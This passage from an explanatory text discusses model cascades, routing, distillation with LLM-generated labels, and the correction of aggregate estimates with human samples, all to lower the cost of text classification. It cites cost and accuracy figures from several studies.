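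A hosted model can also limit how fast a company sends requests. Iqbal and colleagues sent Jev 16,234 requests in about two hours, and it rejected 464 at the first attempt for exceeding the rate limit. All 464 succeeded on a second try, but a bank clearing a backlog after an outage would need to plan for rejected requests.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a stronger model

A company doesn't have to choose one model for every message. A cascade works like this:

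1. A cheap model answers every message and gives a confidence.
2. If the confidence is above a threshold, that answer stands.
3. Otherwise the message goes to a stronger model or a person, whose answer replaces the first one.
4. Before launch, staff choose the threshold on labelled messages that neither model trained on.

In a two-model cascade, the average cost per message is *c*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the prices per message of the cheap and strong models and *a* is the share of the cheap model's answers that are accepted. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the same formula for any number of models. For example, BERT at $0.01 per 1,000 messages could pass one message in five to GPT-6.2 Sol, which cost $0.68 per 1,000 in the churn study. The cascade would cost about $0.15 per 1,000, 79% less than sending everything to Sol.

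A cascade can also be more accurate than either of its models. In an example from the same paper, the first model is right half the time, a checker catches all its mistakes, and the second model gets half of those right. The cascade is therefore right 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, of the time. Real confidence scores are much less reliable than this checker, so real gains are smaller.

Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2026), in *Call My Big Sibling (CMBS)*, tested a cascade that starts with a RoBERTa fine-tuned on all the labels and passes doubtful texts to Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. These are some of the macro-F1 scores when Llama had no training on the task:

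| Data set | RoBERTa alone | Llama alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film phrases) | 87.3 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| SST-2 (film phrases) | 94.6 | 91.4 | 95.1 |
| Film reviews from 2024 | 97.6 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
| ACM (11 research topics) | 70.7 | 35.6 | 70.5 |
| DBLP (10 research topics) | 81.9 | 53.7 | 81.9 |
| WebKB (7 kinds of web page) | 82.3 | 41.9 | 82.1 |

The cascade beat RoBERTa on eight of nine sentiment data sets, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. It did so even on SST-2, where Llama alone scored three points below RoBERTa, because the two models make different mistakes and Llama classifies only the texts on which RoBERTa has low confidence. On the four topic data sets, the cascade brought no significant improvement. When Andrade and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on half the training data beforehand, the cascade also beat RoBERTa on two of the topic data sets, and it roughly matched a Llama fine-tuned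 on all the training data in about half the computing time.

Andrade and colleagues estimate that the zero-shot version takes 8% more time, which is probably too low. In every data set, the added time is 5% of what Llama needs for the whole test set, which would be right if the cascade forwarded one text in twenty. They report that it forwarded between 7.8% and 27% of texts in five data sets, although these figures seem to come from the version with a fine-tuned Llama. If the zero-shot version also forwarded a quarter of SST-2, it would add about 34% to RoBERTa's time. RoBERTa's time includes its training, so a company that runs the finished system for months would see a much larger relative increase in its running costs.

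Starting with the zero-shot model can also work. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) tests Jev on Indonesian regional languages and sends the texts Jev is least sure about to either a locally trained classifier or DeepSeek, a prompted language model. Eight of the nine cascades were at least as accurate as the better of their two models. For emotion classification, Jev alone had a macro-F1 of 0.629 and the trained IndoBERT had 0.647. Sending the 30% of texts that Jev was least sure about to IndoBERT gave 0.676. The cascades with DeepSeek as the second model matched DeepSeek alone and cost 24 to 77% less.

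A system can also combine two prompted models from the same company. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a small model scores students' work and states its confidence in words or numbers, and a larger model takes over the doubtful cases. Compared with always using the large model, this cut costs by 49% for GPT models, 76% for Claude and 81% for Gemini, and cut median response times by 61 to 82%.

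### Showing one model the other's answer

In *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, Beno (2025) fine-tuned ELECTRA, an encoder similar to BERT, on 102,097 labelled reviews. To classify a review, ELECTRA first predicts a label, which then goes into the prompt for a GPT model that makes the final decision. Every review needs both models, so this isn't a cascade.

The label from ELECTRA, a smaller model, helped GPT-4o mini when it had not been fine-tuned. GPT-4o mini scored 79.4 macro-F1 alone and ELECTRA scored 79.1, while together they reached 82.5. When GPT-4o mini changed its answer to follow ELECTRA, it was right 548 times and wrong 412 times. Adding ELECTRA's probabilities or similar solved examples brought no further gain on the combined test set.

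After Beno fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the same reviews, it scored 86.7 alone and 81.1 with ELECTRA's label in the prompt. Including the label during fine-tuning as well raised the second score only to 81.8. A plausible reason is that ELECTRA's predictions added no useful information for a model trained on the same labels, and the fine-tuned model relied on them too much.

Beno calls the ELECTRA and GPT-4o mini pair the most cost-effective option, at $0.12 in fine-tuning costs per point of macro-F1. That figure excludes the GPT calls, which are needed for every review, and the labels, which would cost over $20,000 at $0.20 each. A company that already has the labels could fine-tune GPT-4o mini alone for $16.60 with a minimal prompt and score four points higher than the pair.

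### When a cascade gains nothing

A cascade saves money only if the share of messages the cheap model settles is larger than the cheap model's price divided by the strong model's price. If the cheap model costs half as much as the strong one, it has to settle more than half of the messages. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) adds that the work must include plenty of easy cases. Otherwise most messages reach the strong model, and the company has also paid for the failed first attempts.

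The order of the models in a cascade matters for the same reason. In the Indonesian study, Jev answers every message first, so a team that already has a trained classifier pays for Jev on top of it, which improves accuracy but saves no money. If the team runs its own classifier first, it pays for hosted calls only on the messages its classifier is unsure about.

The second model also has to outperform the first on the messages it receives, whatever its average performance. Llama without training was far worse than RoBERTa on research topics, so forwarding doubtful abstracts to it could not help. The one Indonesian cascade that failed forwarded too few messages, because the second model was weaker on the small sample used to set the forwarding threshold than on the real test.

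Finally, the confidence score may pick out messages that are hard for every model. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) tests this with simulated scores. When the scores reflected only whether the current model was right, and separated right from wrong answers well, adding a third model improved accuracy on four of five benchmarks. When the scores also reflected difficulty shared by the models, the system passed on many questions that the later models also got wrong.

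A company can avoid paying twice for hard messages by sorting them before any model answers. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups similar queries, sends each group to the model with the best balance of errors and cost, and passes an answer to the strong model only if a separate check rejects it. The system was about as accurate as its strong model at a lower cost per token. Its best routing changed with the hardware, so a company would need to repeat the measurements after moving servers. In Walmart's cascade, Rokon and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers first, so the accuracy comes from labels and the cascade only lowers the cost.

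### Letting a prompted model label the training data

A company without labels can also use the expensive model to label training data for a cheap one. In this method, called distillation, the strong model (the teacher) labels several thousand of the company's own messages. The company fine-tunes a small model (the student) on those labels and then uses only the student. Distillation suits very large jobs. *LittleLearner* (2026) used a language model to label a subset of a collection of web pages and trained classifiers to label the rest, because labelling them all with Google's Gemini Flash would have cost about $46 million.

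For ordinary jobs, labels are very cheap. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), 5 million tokens were enough for between 6,567 and 12,765 labels, depending on the length of the texts. That many tokens cost 50 cents at MiniMax M3.1 Flash's input price.

*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM labels with expert labels for training classifiers to decide whether a tweet contains concrete information about a cyber threat. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 11,451 tweets, for about 45 cents at the price the researchers measured, and experts labelled 1,497 others. The researchers fine-tuned four encoders on each set and tested them on 400 more expert-labelled tweets.

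With equal numbers of labels, training on human labels gave an F1 about three points higher than training on model labels. Using all 11,451 model labels narrowed the gap with the 1,497 human labels to between 1.1 and 2.3 points, so the student models reached about 98% of the F1 that human labels gave. Training on both sets together beat human labels alone for only one of the four encoders, probably because the more numerous model labels outweighed the better human ones.

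This was a favourable case for the teacher because the two experts agreed on nearly all tweets. The researchers dropped the 103 they disagreed on, so both training and testing lacked the hardest cases. With the same prompt, Llama's F1 was 0.92 on these tweets but 0.72 on an older set whose annotators had used a broader idea of a threat. In both cases, a student would have learned Llama's interpretation of the prompt.

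The loss is larger on more subjective questions. In *How2Everything* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 73,000 GPT-5 labels to judge whether step-by-step instructions contain a failure. On the human-labelled test cases, it agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time and with the majority of human judges 80.5% of the time. A company that tested its student only against the teacher would therefore measure about half the error rate it would find against human judges. For this reason, *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses teacher labels only for training and a separate benchmark for testing. The best teacher in that study had a macro-F1 of just 0.517 on the benchmark.

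Hate speech is harder still, because annotators in different projects define it differently. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) moves a classifier from one hate-speech data set to another. Llama 3's labels disagreed with the new set's human labels on 25.5% of randomly chosen posts, and on 39.7% of the posts where Llama and a BERT classifier disagreed most. Even so, adding the posts that Llama had labelled with high confidence to 200 human labels raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.765 to 0.865.

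That large gain comes from combining many model labels with human labels that correct some of the models' errors. Human labels correct more errors when they are bought for posts where the models disagree. Of the labels bought this way, 27.3% replaced a wrong one in the training set, compared with 19.1% of those bought for randomly chosen posts.

### Correcting an estimate with a small human sample

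Sometimes a company needs an overall figure, such as the share of messages that are complaints, rather than a decision on each message. Counting the model's labels gives a biased answer if the model under-reports complaints or over-reports them, as Jev's probabilities did with a rare class in the crash-report study. Counting more messages doesn't reduce this bias.

A random sample with human labels can remove the bias. Suppose a model labels 14% of 100,000 messages as complaints. Staff then label 1,000 of the messages, drawn at random, without seeing the model's answers:

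- The model marked 140 of the 1,000 as complaints, and staff agree with 95 of them.
- Staff find 15 more complaints that the model missed, so the true number is 110.
- The model's rate in the sample is therefore 3 points too high, and the corrected estimate for all 100,000 messages is 14% − 3% = 11%.

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Its uncertainty depends on how often the model and the staff disagree. Here they disagree on 60 messages in 1,000, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.5 points either way. The 1,000 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 11%, but with a margin of 1.9 points. The bank would need about 1,660 human labels to reduce that to 1.5, so the model's free labels save it from paying for about 660 more.

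The benefit disappears when the model is often wrong. With errors on a quarter of the messages, as on the hate-speech posts, the corrected estimate would be about as uncertain as one from the human labels alone, and could be more so. The sample that staff label also has to be random. If they label only the messages where two models disagree, they will find a higher error rate than in the whole collection, and the correction will be too large.

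This correction fixes the total but doesn't change the individual labels, so a router trained on the model's labels would still send the 45 wrongly marked messages to the complaints team.

### Where the labels come from

A classifier trained on Llama's labels is trained as a supervised model, but no person labelled its training data. The same router may also have a threshold that staff set using 500 messages and a second model that no one has trained on the task. Such a system combines zero-shot and supervised learning, so it makes little sense to ask which is better for it. Its designer has to decide which labels to buy from people and which to get from a model.

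The bank's $500 buys 2,500 human labels. A sensible split might be 1,000 random messages for testing, setting the threshold and correcting totals, and 1,500 for training, chosen where a prompted model and a first classifier disagree. A prompted model at $0.25 per 1,000 calls could label another 10,000 messages for $2.50. The two human-labeled sets have to stay separate, because testing on the disputed messages would make the router look much worse than it is on ordinary ones.

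People have to label the random sample, because its purpose is to find out where the models are wrong, and its value depends on how reliably they label it. In Lucca's inbox, two annotators hardly agreed on whether an email needed a reply. A correction based on either one's labels would have moved the estimate towards that person's judgement, so the bank's staff would first have to agree on what counts as a complaint.
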